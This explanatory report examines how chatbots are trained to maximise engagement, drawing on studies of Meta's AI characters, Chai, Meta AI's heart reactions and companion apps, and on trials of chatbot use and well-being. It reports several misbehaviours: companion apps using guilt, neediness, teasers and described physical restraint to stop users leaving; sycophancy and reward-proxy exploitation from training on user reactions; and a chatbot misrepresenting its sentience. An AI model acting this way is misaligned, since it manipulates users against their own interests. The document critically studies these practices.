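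Sessions per user can mislead too if a test is short. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes an experiment that gave half of 2.2 million users of a large search engine an older, worse ranking system for 47 days in early 2011. On the first day, queries per session were more than 2% higher than in the control group. Sessions per user also rose for the first three days, then began to fall, but the drop did not become statistically significant until almost two weeks into the experiment. A seven-day test, the usual length at Meta, would have shown more queries and no statistically significant drop in sessions.

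Over the whole experiment, the treatment group was active on only 0.3% fewer days, partly because many people never saw noticeably worse results. Song and colleagues then took about 5,000 people in the treatment group who first made one of the badly affected searches after the third week, and compared them with similar people in the control group. The affected users' daily sessions fell by about 5% within days and by 20% at the worst point. They first searched more and then less, and increasingly used the search engine only for easy jobs such as finding a website they already knew.

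The damage can continue after its cause is gone. In another Bing experiment, a bug gave people a very bad experience, and three months later their behaviour had not fully returned to its earlier level. Such slow effects are hard to detect because sessions per user is a noisy measure. Kohavi and colleagues found that running a test for longer barely narrowed its margin of error, because the differences between users also grew, so the remedy was to include more users from the start.

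Counting visits guards against products that fail their users, because those users can take their questions elsewhere. It protects much less against products that tempt their users, because tempted users keep coming back as long as the visits seem worth it overall. It also undervalues a product that does its job in a single visit, as Priya's chatbot does.

### How far the model applies to chatbots

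The prediction that people leave once a product makes them worse off depends on their estimating the value of a visit accurately, though they don't need to know $p$ and $q$. Suppose someone believes that moreishness is 0.5 when it is 0.9, with the other numbers as in the table. They expect to gain 4 but lose 4 instead. If they never correct the belief, they will keep returning to a product that harms them. The model also leaves out habit, although Allcott and colleagues found that using social media apps today increases the demand for them tomorrow.

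Another objection is that the model leaves out what the impulsive self enjoys. It counts every item after the reflective self has had enough as a pure loss of time. But Tom may have enjoyed the last part of his conversation a little, even if he would rather have gone to bed. If each unwanted item gave him pleasure worth 0.5, a session at $p=0.8$ would be worth 3 to him instead of 1. Longer sessions would still be worse for him, but by only half as much.

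The model also assumes that items are independent, so one video doesn't change how tempting the next will be. This is reasonable for some feeds but a poor fit for conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines chats by heavy chatbot users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to last longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are correlations, and people who already intended to talk for a long time may be more likely to turn romantic. But they are what one would expect if a single reply can affect the rest of the conversation.

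Conversation also gives the reflective self more chances to intervene, because an ordinary chatbot waits for the user to type. Kleinberg and colleagues extend their model to a similar case, in which people must choose the next item from a menu. Having to choose interrupts the impulsive self, but the previews on the menu can tempt it again. If each preview has a 20% chance of tempting the user, a menu of three has a 49% chance. A longer menu also gives the reflective self better options. In their simulations, the menu that maximised engagement tended to be longer than the one that was best for the user, though they also constructed a case in which it was shorter. A chatbot that ends its replies with several suggested questions offers a similar menu.

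Chatbots can also adapt to the person using them, whereas the content in the original model stays fixed. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to systems that learn what kind of user they have. In one example, a chatbot makes money from longer conversations, which suit a student who wants to learn but not an engineer who wants a quick answer. A therapy chatbot might likewise keep people talking by affirming whatever they say, while delaying their progress.

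The engineer can teach the system to be brief by refusing to engage with its long-winded replies, but must give up whatever those replies were worth. When the system's default mostly reflects other people who like long replies, Shirali shows that refusing pays only for users who look far enough ahead. If a brief reply is worth $r_b$ and a long-winded one $r_a$, they must look ahead by more than

$$\frac{r_b}{r_b-r_a}$$

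interactions. With values of 4 and 3, that is four interactions. With values of 4 and 3.8 it is 20, because the user gains so little each time from getting the better reply. Anyone less patient goes along with what the system prefers, and their continued use looks like approval.

A button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. Suppose the values are 4 and 3, long-winded replies hold people's attention for twice as long as brief ones, and pressing the button reduces the user's benefit by 0.1. The user then needs to look ahead only 2.6 interactions instead of four, because they can tell the system what they want without giving up the reply.

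## How are chatbots built to keep people talking?

The company in Kleinberg and colleagues' model lengthens sessions only because it takes length as a sign that users are satisfied. Some makers of AI characters and companions have made engagement itself the goal, and they train their models to increase it. Meta has described its method in unusual detail. Nie and colleagues say they aimed to improve the breadth and depth of engagement with the company's AI characters. They report on 15 versions of the underlying model, which Meta developed between January 2024 and April 2025, starting from its own language model, Llama 3.1. Meta released the characters to the public in July 2024, after version 7, and ran a seven-day A/B test on each of the eight later versions.

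### Meta's training loop

Breadth and depth describe how thousands of people behave over several days, so engineers can't use them to score a single reply. Meta's reward models supply those scores, as part of a six-step loop:

1. Sample recent conversations with users. Software removes private or unsafe material and near-duplicates. At least 10% of the sample must be opening exchanges, and no character may supply more than 3%.
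2. Have trained annotators compare replies. They read the character's description and the conversation so far, then choose the more engaging of two replies. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies.
3. Train reward models to predict the annotators' choices.
4. Generate several replies to each sampled conversation, keep the highest-scoring one if it passes a threshold, and train the chatbot to imitate it.
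5. Let the chatbot write new replies, score them with a reward model, and adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely. This step is reinforcement learning.
6. Release the new version to a test group for seven days, compare breadth and depth with the control group, and start again with fresh conversations.

The main reward model gives each reply a score $r$. The gap between two scores sets the predicted chance that an annotator would choose reply A over reply B:

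$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that an annotator chooses A is 73%. If A scores 4 instead, the chance is 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the annotators' choices as closely as possible.

A reward model matches people's judgments only loosely, because people disagree about what is engaging. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair of replies. The trained model matched about 71% of their choices on pairs where all three agreed, but only about 60% when compared with one annotator picked at random. Guessing would score 50%.

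Annotators are also not users, so Meta trained further models to predict what users do. One estimates p(continue), the chance that the user continues the conversation within ten minutes of receiving a reply. Others predict heart reactions, thumbs up, thumbs down and written feedback. Meta used only the p(continue) and thumbs-up models, and only to help rank candidate replies in step 4.

The engineers kept these predictions out of reinforcement learning because a chatbot could too easily exploit them. Users tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so training on thumbs up encourages flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT, which led the company to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Users also seldom give a thumbs up to a clarifying question, even when it leads to a better answer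 later, so a model that predicts thumbs up will score a long answer higher than a question about what the user meant.

Meta treats a high p(continue) as a sign of engaging and satisfying content, but people also continue for other reasons. Suppose 30% of users write back after a complete answer about boiling an egg, and 45% write back when the same answer ends by asking whether they cook often. The version with the question scores higher, although both give the same information about eggs. A wrong answer could also score well if enough people write back to point out the mistake.

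### Eight public versions

Meta reports that seven of the eight public versions raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, but the individual results are more mixed. In the table, an asterisk marks a change that could easily be due to chance (its 95% interval includes zero). The win rate is how often the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users' conversations | Win rate, internal tests |
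|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.38%* | +3.5%* | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4%* | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05%* | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.41%* | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Breadth and depth each rose in seven versions, and both rose in six. Both increases were statistically significant in only four of those six (versions 10, 11, 13 and 14).

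If every gain had lasted and compounded, depth would have ended about 74% higher than at launch and breadth about 21% higher. These figures are an upper guess more than an estimate, because a week-long test can pick up novelty effects that soon fade, and Nie and colleagues report no direct test of version 15 against version 7.

The failure of version 12 led Meta to cap the win rate at 65%. The engineers write that later versions kept to the cap, but version 14 reached 68.1% by the same reward model (and 64.0% by a second one) and had the largest rise in breadth of any version. Version 12's win rates on users' conversations and in internal tests differed by 27 points, while no other version had a gap of more than 11. A large gap looks like a better warning sign than a win rate above 65%, though it is hard to be sure from only one clear failure.

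Some of the gains came from features rather than better conversation. Letting characters draw pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7% compared with text alone, about the same as version 9's total gain. Version 10 introduced the unrequested pictures, which Nie and colleagues call the main driver of that version's engagement.

Training also changed the characters' style in unintended ways. In one test, the engineers hid emojis from the reward model so it couldn't reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. The engineers had to clean up the training conversations as well as the scores.

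### Did users gain anything?

The characters got better at following instructions. Their score on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, rose from 59.2% in version 2 to 84.8% in version 7. But the standard Llama model of the same size scored 87.5%, so Meta was mostly recovering an ability that its early versions had lost.

A second measure, how often a character's replies break its instructions, is closer to what users want. Many people create their own characters, and someone who sets up a stern Latin tutor presumably wants it to stay stern. Testers mildly challenged the characters, and a language model judged the replies. The share that broke the instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Needless refusals in internal tests also fell, from 19.6% of replies in version 1 to 14.6% in version 15.

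These improvements probably explain little of the later rise in engagement. The biggest lifts came from version 11 onwards, when the IFEval score had almost stopped changing. It was 84.8% in version 7 and 86.7% in version 14.

Nie and colleagues describe the characters as being for entertainment, social connection and well-being, but they don't report measuring well-being, loneliness or learning, or asking people whether they were glad of the time they spent. Version 13's 19.4% increase in depth might therefore have come from characters that people either enjoyed more or found harder to leave. Greater enjoyment is quite plausible for an entertainment product, but the A/B test can't confirm it.

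Engagement can also be defined without using time. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments*, trained an emotional-support chatbot on how conversations ended. They built a simulated user with a set of troubles, let the chatbot try many paths through the conversation, and rewarded the paths after which the simulated user had fully expressed its negative thoughts and feelings. Under this definition, a short conversation can score as well as a long one, but the score tracks user benefit only if the outcome is one the user wants. In the same study, they trained a second chatbot to ask for charitable donations and measured engagement by how much the simulated user agreed to give.

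### Chai's experiments with replies and retries

Training on whether people write back predates Meta's characters. In March 2023, Chai Research, the maker of the companion app Chai, published a simpler method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). Without using annotators, the team labelled a reply as engaging if the user sent another message, and trained a small reward model on millions of these labels. The chatbot then wrote four candidate replies each time, and the user saw the one with the highest score.

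This and later refinements lengthened conversations by up to 70%. The company cared more about retention, which takes a month to measure, so it ran a 30-day test of three reward models. The first predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, the second whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a different one, and the third whether both would happen. The table compares chatbots using each reward model with a chatbot that had none.

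| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three methods, predicting whether people would continue a conversation lengthened conversations the most but improved retention the least. Avoiding replies that people rejected hardly lengthened conversations, but it improved retention about twice as much. A company that judged the methods by conversation length would have picked the worst one for its business. Bing's engineers had learned a similar lesson when they chose to count visits instead of queries.

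The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the ranking is uncertain. But the pattern makes sense, because someone who asks for another reply is complaining about the one they got, while someone who sends another message may be enjoying the conversation, correcting the chatbot or just being polite. Retention isn't the same as benefit either, and Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who found the chatbot captivating would talk longer and return more often.

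### Training on hearts

Meta has also tried training its general assistant, Meta AI, on a more clearly positive reaction, the heart (or "love" reaction) that users can give a reply by holding down on it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. New users who gave hearts to 10 percentage points more of the replies they received on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

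Only about one in 1,000 replies gets a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one, using a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts. They then trained three versions of the assistant with the same rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), varying only the weight on hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
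|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The assistant became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and said goodbye far more often. Users often give a heart to close a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one, and the training reinforced these farewells. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and the most heavily trained version repeatedly wished them well and said goodbye. Even the version with the lower weight on hearts answered one greeting with a farewell.

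The 28% increase is also small in absolute terms, at 28 more hearts for every 100,000 replies, while the number of replies containing "bye" rose by about 2,080. Some of those goodbyes will have been appropriate, but users didn't reward most of them with a heart.

This chatbot had the opposite fault from the one in the earlier egg example. Both heart-trained versions asked roughly half as many closing questions as the baseline. Rewarding hearts favours replies that end a conversation, while rewarding p(continue) favours replies that prolong it, and neither reward depends on whether the user has finished what they came to do. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, so that the assistant says goodbye where a user would expect it. They kept the lower weight as the better balance. Their A/B test measured hearts, so it doesn't show whether the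 more cheerful assistant brought people back or helped them.

### What companions do when users say goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave, so the app can detect when they want to stop. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School study, found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an old chatbot, and in about 12% of those in two newer datasets. Longer conversations were more likely to include one.

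The researchers then tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the companion before saying goodbye, 200 times for each app. Two people read the companions' answers and looked for attempts to make the user stay. They found such attempts in 59% of answers from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. They found none from Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation. The study's reported average of 37% excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31%.

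The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Companion chatbots also acted hurt, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, ignored the goodbye, or described physically holding the user back. Several of these tactics resemble methods used in older products. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms*, found 583 examples of such methods on 17 large apps and websites and sorted them into four strategies: pressuring, enticing, trapping and lulling. Acting hurt is a kind of pressuring, and hinting at something the user would miss is a kind of enticing. Describing physical restraint resembles trapping, though the user can still close the app. Lulling, such as autoplay, keeps people going without thought. It has no obvious counterpart here because someone who says goodbye has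 just decided to leave.

The audit can't establish that a company planned any of this. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and a jealous boyfriend character may cling because its writer wanted it to. Training on continued conversation could also produce clinging unintentionally. But Chai, which had published this kind of training two years earlier, had the lowest rate of hooks of the five, so such training doesn't inevitably make them frequent.

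De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect of the hooks in experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In the main one, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five hooks copied from the apps. People could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

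| Jessie's answer to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let them go | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |

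Every hook kept people longer than the neutral farewell. The study's figure of up to 14 times more engagement is so large mainly because hardly anyone wrote again after a neutral farewell. The most effective hook, the promise of one more thing, kept people about 82 seconds longer, roughly six times as long as the neutral farewell did. That isn't much time for one evening, but an app can use the hook at every goodbye.

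The researchers asked people how they had felt on reading Jessie's answer. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the promised "one more thing". Anger explained extra messages after all five hooks, but not extra time, which fits people sending a quick retort. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained who stayed. A follow-up experiment with 1,160 people again compared the promise with a neutral farewell. Curiosity was clearly higher after the promise, but enjoyment was about the same in both groups, at around 57 out of 100. It made no difference whether people had talked to Jessie for five minutes or fifteen, so the hook doesn't need a long relationship to work.

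The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written back after a hook. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. About 43% contained a polite reply, and some people reassured Jessie or offered to talk later. About 15% contained a complaint, such as calling Jessie creepy. A company that counts messages would record even a reply like "I said I'm going" as a success, because it adds a message and several seconds to the log.

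The promise of one more thing held people longest. Readers recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell but were no more inclined to quit the imaginary company's app. The needy and forceful hooks did make people want to leave for good. A company that tracked retention as well as time spent might therefore drop those hooks and keep the promise of one more thing.

The effect is probably a different size in real life. The participants said goodbye because they were instructed to, rather than because they needed to sleep, and they were talking to an unfamiliar companion. Someone who has talked to the same companion for a year might feel the guilt that these participants did not. Still, the random assignment shows that the last message caused people to stay, and their answers give little sign that they benefited from staying.

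### Questions at the end of an answer

General assistants rarely plead with users to stay, but many end their answers with a question or an offer. Instagram co-founder Kevin Systrom has accused AI companies of using these questions to "juice engagement", NDTV reports. He believes they are trying to raise time spent and daily active users, and wants them to focus on the quality of answers instead. Tom's Guide's *Chatbait is the new clickbait* gives typical examples, such as offering to turn an answer into a step-by-step guide or to check back tomorrow with an update.

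Systrom knows from experience how consumer companies chase such figures, but he was judging the assistants as an outsider. Meta's papers prove that one company has trained chatbots on whether people continue the conversation, but not that any company added closing questions to an assistant to keep people talking. The habit could also come from annotators who reward offers of more help because they find them polite.

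The best argument for closing questions is that people often don't know what to ask. Someone might ask what a blood thinner does and never think to ask which painkillers are risky to take with it. A chatbot that offers to explain this could help them more than one that answers only the literal question. Similarly, an offer to explain pivot tables could help a beginner who asks for a spreadsheet formula and has never heard of them.

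This argument supports some questions much better than others. A clarifying question before the answer, such as whether the user is already taking other medicines, can change what the answer should be. An offer after the answer is useful if it names a next step the user may not know about. Tom's chatbot asked whether he cooked often, which neither clarified his request nor offered him a next step. If a fact matters as much as the one about painkillers does for Priya, the chatbot should include it in the answer rather than ask whether she wants to hear it.

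A teaser is harder to defend because it mentions information and then withholds it. A closing line that promises three surprising facts works like Jessie's "one more thing" and probably relies on the same curiosity. Users may not mind one teaser, but they might mind if every answer ends with one, as seems to have happened with ChatGPT in early 2026.

Users on Reddit and other forums complained that the endings of ChatGPT's replies were annoying and designed for engagement, according to a Particle.news summary of OpenAI's release notes. Some wrote that they had stopped using ChatGPT. OpenAI then updated the model, GPT-5.3 Instant, to use fewer phrases such as "you'll never believe". In May it replaced that model as ChatGPT's default. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) says the new default "asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions" and gives shorter answers.

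These changes count against the idea that OpenAI wants every possible extra message. They don't show that it stopped caring about engagement, since a company that wants people to come back next month also has good reason to remove an ending that drives them away. OpenAI published no figures on how often either model asks a closing question, and did not explain how it decides which ones are unnecessary. An A/B test could help to identify them by removing closing offers for a random group of users and checking whether those users finish fewer tasks, miss things they later wish they had known, or send fewer messages.

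## Does heavier chatbot use improve people's well-being and health?

A company could defend a chatbot that keeps people talking if longer conversations left them happier or healthier. A trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab comes close to testing this. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 American adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress at being separated from it) and problematic use (compulsive use that does harm).

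### What the ChatGPT trial randomised

The researchers randomly assigned each person to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive one. They also randomly assigned each person to choose their own topics, follow a daily personal prompt (such as what they were most grateful for) or follow a daily impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped technology). They did not randomise how long people talked, and every group used ChatGPT.

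People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the month, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. These links held after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and used ChatGPT more as a result. Adjusting for starting scores can't account for this, because the change came later.

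*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) lends some support to the explanation that distress leads to use. People with higher scores on a depression questionnaire used ChatGPT more late at night and used it for mental health in more months, though this is another correlation. In *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written jointly with MIT, OpenAI accepts that the link between long daily use and worse outcomes is not evidence of cause.

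Loneliness fell slightly in all the trial's groups, but the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain the fall.

The comparisons between ways of talking to the chatbot are stronger evidence. The last three columns of the table give the differences from typing at the end of the month. Loneliness is scored from 1 to 4 and dependence from 1 to 5.

| Way of talking | Minutes a day | Loneliness | Dependence | Problematic use |
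|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 4.35 | baseline | baseline | baseline |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Expressive voice | 6.16 | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |

These differences favour voice, but they are small, and Fang and colleagues calculated them after adjusting for minutes of use. That adjustment undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, because the mode people were assigned affected how long they used the chatbot. If one person types and another uses the expressive voice, each for five minutes a day, the typist is probably the keener user, because five minutes is above average for typing and below average for the expressive voice. If keener users tend to be lonelier, typing will look worse than it is.

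Participants randomly assigned to the expressive voice used the chatbot 42% more each day than those assigned to type, an increase of less than two minutes. OpenAI reports that they didn't end the month worse off, which is mildly reassuring because they should have if the extra minutes did much harm. However, the voice may have had benefits that hid a small harm from the extra time. The heaviest user in the trial averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the results may not apply to people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

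For the same minutes of use, people given personal prompts ended up slightly lonelier (by 0.03) but less dependent (by 0.06) than those who chose their own topics.

### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

Psychologists distinguish between liking something, the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, the drive to seek it out. The two usually rise and fall together, but people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less, as happens in severe cases of gambling or drug use. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a friendly chatbot could cause a milder form of this effect. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished.

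Kirk and colleagues controlled the chatbot's friendliness with a steering vector, a pattern of internal activity that makes a model behave in a certain way. If $h$ is the model's normal internal activity and $v$ is the pattern for seeking a relationship, the altered activity is roughly

$$h'=h+\lambda v$$

The researchers used five versions of the chatbot, with $\lambda$ from −1 to 1. A positive $\lambda$ made the chatbot joke, express feelings and show a personal interest in the user, and a negative one made it cold and formal. Users could not easily override this by asking for a different tone, as they could with a written instruction to be friendly. The researchers randomly assigned the version, the topic (personal and emotional matters or British politics) and whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations.

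The table compares people who had a warm version with people who had a cold one. The first five rows use scales from 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
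| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 SD (not significant) |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but the gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth as they tired of the warm versions and grew used to the cold ones. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with the warmer versions. People also felt less understood over the weeks, so their growing attachment didn't come from a deepening relationship.

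The rise in sadness is less alarming than it sounds, because it came mainly from the final week, when people were about to lose access to the chatbot. The trial fixed how often people talked to it, so "wanting" here means reported feelings and intentions, not extra use. Kirk and colleagues tested behaviour once, by offering people extra time at the end to say goodbye to the chatbot. About 44% accepted, but overall, people with warm versions weren't significantly more likely to accept than people with cold ones.

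For 23% of participants, wanting went up while liking went down. However, chance alone would produce this pattern in about a quarter of people, since two trends that can each rise or fall give four combinations. The difference between the randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. When warmth was combined with emotional conversations, it was one more for every 11.

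Over a month, the chatbot's warmth had at most a very small average effect on emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to +0.05 SD). People felt better immediately after talking to a warm version, but this effect shrank over the month. Giving the chatbot memory made no difference to health. People assigned to emotional topics ended the month in slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed politics.

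A separate trial suggests that this last difference arose because people who talked about their feelings missed a benefit, not because the conversations harmed them. In that trial, 1,506 people had just one conversation and answered the same questions a month later. A month of emotional conversations left people in about the same emotional health as a single conversation, while a month of political ones left them in better emotional health. This comparison is weaker because the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two trials.

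Liking and attachment both peaked at moderate warmth, around $\lambda=0.5$. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 had a $\lambda$ of about 0.28. Companies that train chatbots on people's reactions to single conversations will overestimate how much people like a warm chatbot after a month.

### People who use AI for companionship

Volunteers who follow a schedule for a month may differ from people who choose an AI companion and keep it for years. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, and 237 of them also donated their chats. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026. The researchers surveyed each person only once and did not randomly assign how much anyone used the chatbot.

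More intensive use went with higher well-being overall. But people who said they used chatbots mainly for companionship, about 12% of the sample, had lower well-being than others who used them equally intensively. Leaving out a constant and controls such as age, one of the study's models is

$$\text{well-being}=0.30\,I-0.40\,C-0.31\,(I\times C)$$

where $I$ is intensity in standard deviations from the average, and $C$ is 1 for people whose main use was companionship and 0 for everyone else. For most people, one more standard deviation of intensity went with well-being 0.30 higher. For companionship users the figure was 0.30 − 0.31, or almost exactly zero. Heavier use in this group therefore went with neither better nor worse well-being. They had lower well-being at average intensity, and the gap between them and other users was larger among heavy users because the others scored higher.

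Besides time, the study's intensity scale covers how many chatbots people used, how far they had built them into their routines, and whether they felt proud of using them. Cheerful people may give high answers both to these questions and to those about well-being. The results also depended on how the researchers measured companionship. Intensity no longer had a clear link with well-being in a model that measured companionship from the donated chats. When the researchers identified it from people's descriptions of their chatbots, the difference between companionship users and others no longer varied with intensity.

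People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, so loneliness could explain both the use and the low well-being. More intense use was also more strongly linked to higher well-being among people with small social networks. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a possible sign that heavy chatbot use weakens the benefits of having friends. The same result would appear if chatbots did more good for people who already had few friends. But Zhang and colleagues found no sign that using chatbots for companionship made up for a small network.

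*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again an average of 12 months later, to help determine whether differences in chatbot use come before or after differences in well-being. Intensity of use at the start did not directly predict well-being at the end. However, people who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and intensive users at that point had slightly lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person. The indirect link from early intensity to later well-being was very small (−0.03).

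The follow-up measured current use, time with people and well-being in one survey, so it can't show whether chatbot use reduced people's time with friends or whether people lost touch with friends and then talked to chatbots more. Nearly two thirds of the original sample didn't take part in the follow-up, and they may have fared differently.

### The case for Ash

Slingshot AI, which makes the mental-health support chatbot Ash, argues that more use goes with better health. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe how the company uses AI agents to study conversations and propose changes to Ash's instructions. The company tests each proposal on users for about 48 hours and keeps the one with the best next-day retention if it beats the current version. After eight rounds, retention had risen by an estimated 13%. Multiplying the measured gains would give 29%, but the researchers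 lowered the estimate because the winner of a test often owes part of its gain to luck.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they ultimately care about symptom change, but say it is costly to measure and too slow to guide each update. They call retention an "adequate proxy" for improvement on the PHQ-9, a nine-question scale of depression symptoms, because Ash's heavier users improve more. The company can also log retention automatically, while many users don't finish questionnaires, and an app can't help people who never open it again. Clinicians review every proposed change, and the company rejects versions that do worse on tests for safety or sycophancy.

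*Engagement Phenotypes for a Sample of 102,684 AI Mental Health Chatbot Users* (Wolfe, Su and colleagues, 2026) links use to improvement. The study sorted users into five groups by their patterns of use. Among 298 people who filled in the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, at the start and three weeks later, depression fell by about half a standard deviation (SD). In a larger sample of 23,813, depression scores estimated by a model fell by 0.54 SD among the "power users" and by 0.13 SD among early dropouts.

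Researchers call this a dose-response pattern, because people who took more of the treatment improved more. A chatbot that has no effect can produce the same pattern if people who are already improving are more likely to keep using it. Suppose 1,000 equally depressed people start using such a chatbot. Over three weeks, half improve by 6 points for other reasons, such as a new job, and the rest stay the same. Those who feel better credit the chatbot, so 60% of them keep using it, compared with 20% of the others.

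| | People who recovered | People who did not | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept using the chatbot | 300 | 100 | 4.5 points |
| Stopped using it | 200 | 400 | 2.0 points |

On average, the people who stayed improved by 2.5 points more than those who left, although the chatbot helped nobody. Adjusting for depression at the start would not change this difference, because everyone started with the same score. Selection can also work the other way and make a helpful chatbot look harmful. If people tend to leave once they feel well, so that 20% of those who recovered stay and 60% of the others do, then those who stay improve by 1.5 points on average and those who leave by 4.

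Suppose the company adds a teaser to the end of each conversation, and the share of unrecovered people who keep using the chatbot rises from 20% to 40%. Overall retention rises from 40% to 50%, but the teaser hasn't improved anyone's depression. Even if using Ash helps people, a change that brings them back the next day might not lead them to use the part that helps.

A second study of Ash has the same problem. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, followed 1,284 new users who answered questions at the start and again in week four. Life satisfaction, relationships, sleep and the number of days people left home all improved, by 0.14 to 0.26 SD. But the study had no comparison group, and people may download a mental-health app when they feel at their worst, so some would have improved anyway.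 The results also exclude everyone who gave up before the week-four questions, and those who remained were heavy users, with a median of 19 active days out of 28.

Within this group, people with more active days, sessions and minutes did slightly better, but the number of messages they sent was not significantly associated with their daily functioning. Life satisfaction was 0.027 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, for each extra active day. If this link were entirely causal, a reminder that added three active days over the month would raise life satisfaction by only about 0.08 points. A randomised test would need more than 10,000 people in each group to reliably detect an effect that small. Ash may have enough users for such a test, but few fill in questionnaires. Only 298 of the 102,684 people in the earlier study completed the depression scale at both points.

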